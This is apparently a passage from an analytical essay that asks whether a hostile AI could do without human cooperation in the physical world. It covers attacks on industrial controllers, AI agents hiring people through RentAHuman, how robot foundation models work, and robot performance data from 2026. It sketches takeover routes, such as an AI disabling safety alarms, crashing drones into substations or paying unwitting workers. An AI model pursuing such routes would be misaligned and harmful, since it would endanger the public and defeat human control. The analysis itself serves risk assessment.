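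The campaign against American infrastructure was more organised. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced in April that it and other agencies had found attackers exploiting Internet-connected controllers in several infrastructure sectors. In their joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), the agencies attributed the attacks to groups linked to Iran, and they still described the activity as ongoing when they updated the advisory on 22 July. *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions disrupted operations and financial losses at several organisations.

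*Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), an account of the July update by the security consultancy IOActive, reports that attackers at one American site changed a controller's program to disable its safety shutdown and alarms, so that unsafe conditions could develop unnoticed. People can only switch off a machine in time if they know something is wrong, and the attackers had disabled the alarms that would have warned them. The update also added Siemens and Schneider Electric to a list of targets that had begun with Rockwell Automation, so the campaign did not depend on one manufacturer's equipment.

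The agencies blamed people, not AI, for these attacks. AI developers and government institutes have found in tests that the leading models are becoming much better at cyberattacks in general. An AI that could do what these groups did would have the same physical power over the machinery.

Industrial controllers can work without people only for a while. A waterworks can run untouched for hours, but staff still bring the chemicals and replace worn seals. A controller is also limited to what its plant's equipment can do, so it can raise the pressure until a pipe bursts but can't repair the pipe.

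Owners can defend an exposed controller by disconnecting it from the Internet, and the plant can usually keep working without the connection. Crowell & Moring repeats the advice to disconnect or protect such devices immediately. The choice is harder when an AI runs the plant for its owner, because removing the AI may mean stopping production or finding staff who remember how to run the plant by hand. At a waterworks, a stoppage soon leaves people without water.

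### People hired online

An AI that needs something carried or photographed can also pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched for this purpose in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) search for workers, post jobs, choose among applicants and arrange payment. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that the number of profiles does not show how many people have been paid.

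People have certainly done some jobs. *Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". But the client was Peter Weiler, an artist trying out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, though the listing gave no reason for the task.

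The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings themselves. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a similar pattern in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), which examined 779 listings from May, at least 778 of them from RentAHuman. The site's data labelled the client as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names.

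These labels are poor evidence, though. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) looked at 303 listings in February and found that clients had posted 99 of them through channels meant for software. All 99 were labeled "human", and people may well have posted some of them, since they can use those channels too. So nobody outside the company can say how many jobs AI agents have commissioned on their own initiative.

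There is even less evidence of finished work. Clients had marked 37 of the 303 February listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available places. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779 May listings. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that four registered workers told El País they had never received a job from an AI. One of them, whose account held three dollars, said he was never paid for tasks he had done.

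The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, so willing workers do not seem to be scarce. Premise 2 rests on the extra assumption that an AI would find human help hard to get. Help with small, harmless-looking jobs appears to be easy to get, and the walker in Porto did not need to know what the job was for. This doesn't mean that thousands of people would help to build something alarming, or keep quiet about it.

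An absent client also has to find out whether the work was done. YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the listings asked for action in the physical world, while 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof and 26.6% for a video. A photograph may be enough to show that a sign is in the right place, but it would be poor evidence that somebody had repaired a transformer properly.

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, offers better evidence of sustained work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company's agent Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Another agent advertised for a barista at a café in Sweden, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco workers and guarantees their pay, so people remain responsible for the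 arrangement.

The café also shows that staff contribute common sense as well as labour. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's account of its AI manager, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf named the "Hall of Shame". Staff who can overrule a bad order for eggs may also notice a dangerous order, so their common sense is a safeguard as well as a help to the AI.

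Hired people can do by far the widest range of tasks in the table, but they do not refute premise 2, because they are the cooperating people it refers to, at least if unwitting work counts as cooperation. Every agent on RentAHuman is also supposed to have a human client. According to Clubic, the site's terms make that client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the workers. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to evade this rule or find an owner who did not care.

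### Breaking things and keeping them running

These machines are much better suited to causing damage than to maintaining an economy. An AI could send a drone to photograph or crash into a large transformer in an electricity substation. It might use a controller to disconnect the transformer, or to stop the protective equipment from disconnecting it when necessary. A laboratory could analyse the transformer's insulating oil, but only after somebody had collected a sample. If the transformer fails, only hired people, of the four classes in the table, can drive out, make the site safe, lift the old unit away and connect a new one.

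Premise 2 is therefore false for some kinds of damage. Intruders have already changed what industrial machinery does without its operators' consent, and one of the class breaks Schneier worries about could give intruders access to many sites at once. It is less clear whether such damage could destroy or permanently overpower humanity, as premise 1 requires. Most reported incidents were local, and repair crews can respond. An AI that brought down the electricity supply would need those same crews to restore power to its own data centres. A biological weapon would not have to damage the grid, so a self-driving laboratory deserves more concern than its narrow range of tasks would suggest, although people still prepare and load its materials.

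Premise 2 is still close to true for the ordinary work of an industrial economy. Each machine in the table does one kind of job, in a place that people have prepared for it, and stops when people no longer supply and repair it. An AI could combine the machines and pay people to carry things between them, but it would need far more than a site with a few hundred listings to direct workers across whole industries. Building more of the same machines would not close the gap alone, because another thousand drones would need more people to charge and repair them.

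A general-purpose robot would be valuable to an AI because the physical jobs it would otherwise need people to do are so varied. The same machine could in principle change a drone's battery, fill the reagent trays in a laboratory and fit a new valve at a waterworks. To do so, it would have to handle unfamiliar objects in buildings designed for people.

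## How robot foundation models turn an instruction into movement

A general-purpose robot would need software that can handle jobs nobody programmed in advance. Engineers used to write or train a separate program for each task, but many now use a robot foundation model. A common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements.

How these models get their skill matters to the embodiment objection. If better language models automatically made robots dexterous, the physical bottleneck would not last long once AI could plan against people. It could last longer if dexterity needs its own data and practice.

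### From the instruction to the arm

Suppose someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. The robot's software gathers the words, the latest picture from each camera and the current angle of each joint. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first model from the company Physical Intelligence turns these inputs into movement.

The words and pictures go into a vision-language model, a network that has learned from the web how words relate to pictures. The model converts them into long lists of numbers that reflect, among other things, which part of the picture shows the cup. A smaller network, the action expert, combines these lists with the joint angles and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of commands for the joints and grippers. In π0, a chunk has 50 commands, enough for one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 25,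 its cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

This loop contains no plan for the whole job. The arm reaches towards the cup because arms in the training recordings did so when the pictures and words were similar. A few seconds later the gripper is around the cup and the pictures have changed, so the movement that best fits the recordings is to lift.

### Action tokens and flow matching

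A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a fixed list, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Early VLAs produced movement the same way. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token, so an action became a short string that the model could write like a sentence. Engineers train such a model to minimise

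$$L_{\text{token}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}, o)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The observation o consists of the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles. The tokens z₁ to zₙ encode the movement in a recording, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The total is small when the model gives a high probability to what the recorded arm did. Language models train on the same objective, called cross-entropy, so robot engineers could borrow methods from language modelling.

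Generating movement one number at a time is slow. A two-armed robot in π0's training data needs 14 numbers for each command, so at 50 commands a second, the model would have to generate 700 numbers one after another for each second of movement. Physical Intelligence's FAST method shortens this sequence. According to AI Engineer, an industry website, FAST applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, and then byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent combinations their own tokens. Smooth movements consist mostly of slow waves, so they need fewer tokens.

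Flow matching needs no tokens. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns them into a movement over a few steps. To train the network, engineers take a recorded chunk A, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The number τ runs from 0, where the mixture is all noise, to 1, where it is the recorded movement. Training then minimises

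$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The network's output is v_θ, the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and 𝔼 is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. The network learns the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the recorded value for one joint is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway between them the mixture is 0.1, and the right output is 1.0, the recorded value minus the noise. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the software starts at −0.4 and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the network's output. If every output is right, it arrives at 0.6. Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating movements works only with the sign given here. In diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, the network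 usually learns to predict the noise.

Both methods can handle recordings that show different ways to do the same task. If half the recordings show an arm going around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that gives a single guess may output the average and knock the bottle over. A token model can give each route a probability, and flow matching can produce either one, depending on the noise it starts from. But a single guess is sometimes good enough. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes a model trained with a standard regression loss, which penalises the distance between the predicted movement and the recorded one.

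Some newer models combine tokens with flow matching. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the large vision-language part of *π0.7* on FAST tokens and the small action expert on flow matching, and kept flow-matching errors from altering the vision-language part. They found token training more stable, while the action expert is faster when the robot is running. X Square Robot (2026), a Shenzhen company, also uses both objectives in its open-source Wall-OSS-0.5, but lets training on movements reshape the vision-language part. The company reports that performance on real robots fell substantially when it removed key components of the recipe.

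### A slow planner and a fast controller

Action chunks are one way to control a robot with a large, slow model. On the graphics card that Black and colleagues used, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk: 14 to encode the pictures, 32 to process the scene and the instruction, and 27 for the ten flow-matching steps. A robot running at 50 commands a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, so producing them one at a time would take more than three times too long. Each chunk instead supplies a second of movement, and the robot carries out half of it before switching to a new chunk.

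The robot cannot react to anything it sees during that half-second. If the cup slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm keeps moving towards where the cup was. The later π0.7 computes its next chunk while the arm is still executing the previous one. Its training includes simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which helps the new movement follow smoothly from the old.

Figure's Helix model divides the work between two networks. A planner with 7 billion parameters updates 7 to 9 times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters issues 200 commands a second. At 8 updates a second, the planner sends a new summary of the goal every 125 milliseconds, and the controller issues 25 commands between updates. If the cup slips, the controller can respond to the latest image without waiting for the planner, but if someone calls out that it is the wrong cup, the correction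 has to go through the planner first.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added to handle balance and contact. This network has only 10 million parameters and issues 1,000 commands a second, five for every target the controller sets.

Longer jobs may also need a high-level model that splits them into steps. Given "clean the kitchen", it can output "open the fridge door", and then the next step when the scene has changed. π0.7 can also accept an image of how the scene should look when the step is done. A separate model generates this image and replaces it at least every four seconds. The image can show exactly how the gripper should hold the handle, which would be tedious to put into words.

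### From RT-2 to the models of late 2026

RT-2 established the basic method of training a model on web data and then on robot recordings. OpenVLA, from 2024, was a 7-billion-parameter model of the same kind that anyone could download. When Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on their own recordings, it struggled with tasks such as folding shirts and clearing tables, and they blamed its inability to produce action chunks. They had built the competing model, π0, and given it more training, but a version of π0 with no more training steps than OpenVLA also did better.

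Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024. π0.5, released in April 2025, could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Success on objects, places or tasks missing from the training data is called transfer. In March 2026 the company added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, and in April it released π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included no recordings of those arms handling laundry. It gripped the cloth from directly above, while people steering the smaller robot used for the recordings had often tilted the gripper, so it was doing more than replaying their movements.

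Other companies settled on similar designs. *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced the chip maker NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, which uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and a diffusion-based network to generate movement. The first Helix controlled a humanoid's upper body, and Helix 02 added the legs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) for many kinds of robot, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, and a separate reasoning model that plans tasks with several steps. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes the reasoning model as a higher-level controller. In June 2026, Alibaba launched a VLA called Qwen-RobotManip, which Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era* says it built on one of its own 4-billion-parameter vision-language models.

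In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload recordings, adapt its latest models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. A distant data centre then computes the robot's movements. Connecting an AI in a data centre to someone's robot arm may soon be an ordinary commercial service, although the owner can still unplug the robot.

### World models, simulation and robot recordings

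Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists three alternatives to building on a vision-language model. One is to start from a world model, which predicts what a camera will record next. The humanoid maker 1X uses a model to generate video, then derives the robot's actions from that video. Ordinary video shows how cloth drapes and how a full cup tips, which captions rarely describe, though it doesn't record the commands sent to a robot's joints.

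World models such as Alibaba's Qwen-RobotWorld can also predict the result of a movement before the robot makes it, and generate artificial video for training other models. The image generator in π0.7 is a small world model, so this approach overlaps with the VLA. A generated video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, and a robot that follows it will miss its target.

Another option is to train mostly in simulation. *‘AI Brains’ Are Coming for Blue Collar Work* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Skild AI trained its model on more than 100,000 simulated robot bodies. The model can then adapt to situations it did not meet in training, such as a broken leg or a jammed wheel. Figure trained Helix 02's balance network entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. It varied the simulated conditions at random so that the network would also cope with real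 ones, and says the network replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

Simulation works well for walking and balance because engineers can model a rigid body on a hard floor fairly accurately. Wet dishes, tangled cables and crumpled shirts are much harder to model.

Generalist AI, another company on Epoch AI's list, relies on a large collection of recordings of real robot interactions. These recordings capture real friction and mistakes, but someone has to produce them.

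All of these companies expect broad training to work better than training a new model from scratch for each task. The best evidence Epoch AI cites is a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model, fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks, matched or beat single-task models on nearly all of those tasks. Epoch AI adds that the harder tasks still need this fine-tuning for the best results.

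### Where the data comes from

Robot companies have had to make most of their own training data, because hardly anyone had a reason to record joint angles during chores such as washing up. Language models, by contrast, could be trained on text that people had already put on the web.

| Model | Main training data | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Recordings of people steering robots | About 500 |
| π0 | Demonstrations on robots | About 10,000 |
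| Qwen-RobotManip | Public robot recordings, human video and synthetic data | More than 38,000 |
| DYNA-2 | Video filmed from people's own viewpoint | More than 1 million |

For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take roughly 750 million hours, about 75,000 times the length of π0's recordings. This is only a rough guide, because an hour of camera images holds far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it repeats from one moment to the next. VLAs also start with what their vision-language model learned from the web, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from robot recordings.

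Demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task, are the most direct source of training data because they pair each picture with the right command. They are slow to collect, so Ai and colleagues added failed attempts, recordings of robots controlled by earlier models, and videos of people doing tasks themselves.

A model that copies everything will copy the failures too, so the developers labelled the robot recordings with the speed of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, the software sets the model's input labels to quality 5 and no mistakes.

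They tested this with recordings of people using robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. They trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the whole set, each with and without the labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the models worse without labels, but models trained with labels kept improving. The labels make much more data usable, since a company no longer has to throw away its robots' clumsy attempts.

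The variety of the training data matters as well as the quantity. π0.7 did much worse on new short tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks than when they removed a random fifth. A thousand more hours of data on folding shirts may do little to help a robot fit a valve.

Researchers found that language models' errors fall along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase, so they could estimate what a larger training run would achieve before running it. Robotics has less evidence of this kind. X Square Robot says the average score on unseen tasks rose from 24.2 to 53.6 as it extended training from 50,000 to 400,000 steps. That shows a benefit from longer training, but it doesn't show whether more data would help.

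Dyna Robotics (2026) makes the boldest claim, that performance improves smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human video. Its model, DYNA-2, learns to predict the next video frame and the next action, and the first stage of training uses no robot data. The company then adapts the model to a particular robot. In one case, 13 minutes of data was enough for a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap.

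If this result holds up, the shortage of robot recordings will matter much less, because filming people at work is far cheaper than having them steer robots. Physical Intelligence had also reported in December 2025 that models gain the ability to learn robot tasks from human video as they scale. But Dyna's claim comes from a press release, and its curve averages over only about 15 benchmark tasks. We can't use that curve to work out how many hours of video a robot would need to learn to repair a power station.

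### Practice on real robots

A model trained only to imitate people also copies their hesitations. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve by trial and error instead. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person or program scores each attempt, such as 1 for a well-folded box and 0 for a crushed one.

The score comes at the end of an attempt that may contain thousands of commands, so it is hard to tell which commands helped. Engineers often train a second network to estimate the chance of success at each moment. Training then makes a movement more likely in similar situations if the estimate rose after it, and less likely if the estimate fell.

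Learning by trial and error is much slower on a robot than on a computer. Thousands of copies of a language model can work on maths problems at once while a program checks their answers. A robot can fold boxes only as fast as its arms move, somebody has to bring more boxes, and a bad attempt can damage the gripper.

Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning on a general robot model in π\*0.6, announced in November 2025, to produce specialist versions for tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. In March 2026, the company described a faster method that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

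Ai and colleagues then added recordings of the specialists' practice to π0.7's training data. The single general model matched the specialists on these tasks, and got more done per hour at building boxes and at the harder laundry task. The model did worse when trained without the recordings of robots working on their own.

A few robots can do the slow practice, engineers can add the results to the next model, and every compatible robot can then download the skill. If missing skills are the main thing holding robotics back, one software update could make a large existing fleet much more capable.

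### What better language models add

Progress in language models helps robots most with understanding what to do. Black and colleagues found that π0 followed instructions much better than a smaller model that had not started from a vision-language model. Because the two models differed in size, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the vision-language model's training on web data. In an example from Figure, a robot running Helix picked up a toy cactus when someone asked for "the desert item".

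General language models can also do the planning. Epoch AI expects them to be used more for working out what a task requires and tracking progress, and notes that Figure already connects its robots to OpenAI's models for this. Figure also used a vision-language model in preparing its training data. From clips of robot movements, the model generated the instruction that might have led to each one, so people didn't have to write them.

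Physical skill carries over much less. Text seldom describes how hard to grip a wet glass, and the web has nothing like the readings from Helix 02's fingertip sensors, which can detect a force of three grams. The vision-language model inside π0.7 has only 4 billion parameters, partly because larger models take longer to run. A more intelligent language model can give such a robot better instructions but does not improve its physical skill.

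More detailed instructions can improve a robot's performance. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The engineers then trained a high-level model on that person's instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot could do the task without the person's help.

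After a long search of the training data, the company found two of its own recordings that involved an air fryer, as well as some public data from a different robot. The company thinks the model's knowledge came from both robot recordings and web data, but could not tell how much each contributed.

The coach supplied only words, which a language model can also supply. An AI might therefore be able to teach robots new jobs without human help, as long as the jobs consist of movements the robots can already make. It could not talk a robot through a delicate movement that the robot's model had never learned to produce. For that, the AI would need suitable recordings, time for robots to practise, or an accurate enough simulation.

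## What autonomous robots can and cannot do in 2026

A company's video of a robot making a bed rarely shows how often the robot fails, how long it takes or whether it could make a different bed. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI looked for this information on 14 tasks and gave each task one of five grades. The review covers only autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and act without human control. It excludes most industrial robots in use today, which follow a fixed script or have a person steering them.

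| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled surroundings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
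| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places or for limited purposes | Taking a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades are navigation tasks. Epoch AI thinks navigation is ahead mainly because errors matter less. A robot that crosses a room ten centimetres off course usually does no harm, but a gripper that misses a glass by ten centimetres has failed. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to real robots. Thousands of self-driving trucks already haul loads in remote mines with little human oversight.

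Warehouse picking does involve handling objects, but the owner can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle one. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Package sorting is less advanced. Figure filmed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour without cuts and claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot worked at about a quarter of an average person's speed.

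Robots' success at household work depends heavily on the object. DYNA-1, an earlier model from Dyna Robotics, folded more than 850 flat, uniform napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention. The company reports a 99.4% success rate at roughly 60% of human speed. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. On its hardest tasks, which included unlocking a door with a key, its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person.

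Assembly is harder still. Epoch AI found no robot that had attempted to wire up a PC. Robots have plugged connectors into sockets that are easy to reach, and the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But the inside of a computer case is cramped and hard to see into. The closest example of furniture assembly was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

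### Results from later in 2026

Developers have improved their models since then, but independent tests have produced much less flattering results than the companies' own. *RoboDojo* (2026) compared ten models on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. No company took part in the official evaluation, and three people scored each attempt under a double-blind protocol. The researchers supplied 100 training demonstrations for each task. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 12.8% of its 180 attempts. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one task and never succeeded at seven others.

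They also tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks. The best model completed 8.8%, while experts steering the same simulated arms completed 76%. Each expert had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, so they were far from typical users. Their results still show that most of the tasks were possible with the arms provided.

The companies' figures could still be accurate despite these scores, because a company can choose tasks that suit its robot and collect as much data for them as it likes. The 30 models didn't include π0.7 or Figure's Helix, and π0.5 was more than a year old by then. Developers have to release their models to get a verified place on the public ranking, and many companies prefer not to, so independent tests are likely to lag behind the best systems.

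Rankings also depend on the test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6% for the model it introduces on 11 tasks from another real-robot benchmark, against 12.7% for π0.5. But π0.5 did about twice as well as StarVLA-α on *RoboDojo*'s simulated tasks.

The companies' own results are better and are improving quickly. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Generalist AI's GEN-1 model, released in April, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, after the company collected more than 500,000 hours of physical data. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt some new tasks after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. In one test, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush was given a banana instead, and it turned the banana sideways and swept with that. The company compares such a demonstration to a reminder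 of something the model could almost do already.

In September, Figure published results for Helix 2.5 in 30 homes where it had not trained the robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. These are also the company's own figures, but a company that only wanted to impress people would probably not have chosen a test its robots failed 44% of the time.

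### Robots on production lines

Factories have the longest records of robots at work, though nearly all the numbers come from the companies involved. One of the best-known deployments was Figure's at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours of running. BMW Group gives almost identical totals, and Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots did the work.

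Figure's targets were for the robot to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and get through a shift without anyone having to pause or reset it. Figure's account doesn't give results for any of these targets, but some coverage reports them as results. *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, credits the robot with more than 99% accuracy and no interventions.

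Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* divides the published hours by the number of parts and gets a rough speed of about one part every 50 seconds. At three parts a cycle, that makes 150 seconds, against a target of 84. The robots may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the line, so they could still have met the target, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether they did. Centrum.cz also points out that the robot did the same operation throughout, while the people around it switched between jobs and dealt with anything unusual.

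BMW has since given Figure a more varied job. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes a plan for the newer Figure 03 to take mixed parts out of large containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. The announcement contains no performance data.

In China, Leju Robotics has put humanoid robots to work at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings for cars. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. These appear to be the companies' own figures. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

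A robot's slowness matters less because it can work longer hours than a person, as Epoch AI also argues. In 20 hours, one of Leju's robots could load between 1,800 and 2,057 parts. A worker who loaded one part every 15 seconds for eight hours would load 1,920. But the robot would have to run the full 20 hours without stopping, and somebody would have to deal with the parts it got wrong.

Xiaomi's car factory offers a rare record of a robot improving at one job. In March 2026 its humanoid handled special nuts at one station for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time. CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that by July the company was claiming 98%, compared with about 99% for people. CHIP calculated that at 76 seconds a cycle, the robot would make almost eight mistakes in an eight-hour shift and a person almost four. The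 robot's success rate was 90% on two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and folding empty containers.

According to Lebanon 24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*, the Shanghai company AgiBot streamed a six-day shift and claimed that a group of its robots did more than 60,000 inspection and handling tasks over 64 hours with 99.99% success, which would mean about six failures. UBTech, another Chinese maker, admits in Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that its Walker S2 humanoid reaches 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

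A success rate does not show how much help the robot had. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) advises buyers to ask how many hours a robot runs between unplanned interventions, and what share of a shift it completes without anyone steering it. CHIP notes that Xiaomi has not disclosed how often people had to step in. If every failure required a person, a robot with a 98% success rate and a 76-second cycle would need help about once an hour.

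### Why transfer matters so much

A robot that loads one kind of part at one station may be worth buying, but it is closer to an ordinary machine than to a worker. People can start a new job after a short explanation because most of what they already know still applies. Epoch AI concludes that the main bottleneck for robots is transferring skills to new objects, places and tasks, and that nobody should assume a robot can do this unless its developer has tested for it.

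In Physical Intelligence's demonstration, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Epoch AI suspects that the robot had been trained on those particular locks. It might have failed with a lock fitted upside down. To be useful as a caretaker, a robot would need to open locks it had not practised on.

Small changes can make a robot fail. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that in earlier benchmarks, general robot models usually performed worse with a different camera angle or starting position than with different lighting or backgrounds. That makes sense for a model that turns pictures into joint movements, because the same movement still works when the wallpaper changes but may miss when a cup or the camera has moved.

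The benchmarks also suggest that a new goal is harder than a familiar one. In *RoboDojo*'s simulation, eight tasks required skills from the training data but set new goals, such as picking up an object the model had no demonstrations for. No model completed more than 1.7% of these attempts, whereas the experts completed almost 80%. The word "generalist" can be misleading here. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), the benchmark from which StarVLA-α's 11 tasks came, a generalist model has been trained on every task in the test, with about 50 demonstrations of each for a given type of robot.

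In factories, people do much of the adapting. Leju's robots could not hold the bearings steadily when they arrived, and needed about 15,000 practice grasps while engineers adjusted the grip and the software. According to City News Service's article, simulated data alone can bring a model to an estimated score between 30 and 60, and data from training grounds to about 80. Only data from the production line, with its oil stains and badly placed parts, gets it above 98. At Xiaomi, the success rate in unusual situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63%, according to Леви, still far below the 98% for the ordinary job.

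Even if an AI controlled all of today's robots, it would therefore struggle to do without people. Most of the robots would need new demonstrations or practice to take on new jobs, and people currently provide or supervise most of that. Some newer results suggest this dependence is weakening. Ai and colleagues found that when π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms, it succeeded as often as expert operators on their first try with the same arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience steering robots. GEN-1.5's results with single demonstrations also suggest less dependence on people, and a robot could in principle supply the demonstration itself.

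### The arithmetic of long tasks

Most useful work takes many steps, and a robot can fail at any of them. Suppose a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that one failure ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A success rate that looks excellent in a short video can be too low to be useful for a long job. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% a step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time.

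DYNA-1's errors did not compound, because each of its 850 napkins was a separate task. A bad fold spoiled one napkin, and the robot went on to the next. If the napkins had been 850 steps in assembling one machine, and any mistake had ruined it, a 99.4% success rate per step would have given the robot less than a 1% chance of finishing.

People also make mistakes during long jobs, but they usually notice and correct them. Suppose a robot can put right a fraction r of its errors before they do any lasting damage. The effective success rate of each step is then

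$$q = p + r(1-p)$$

and the chance of finishing the task is qⁿ. For 20 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | No recovery | Half of errors put right | Four in five put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
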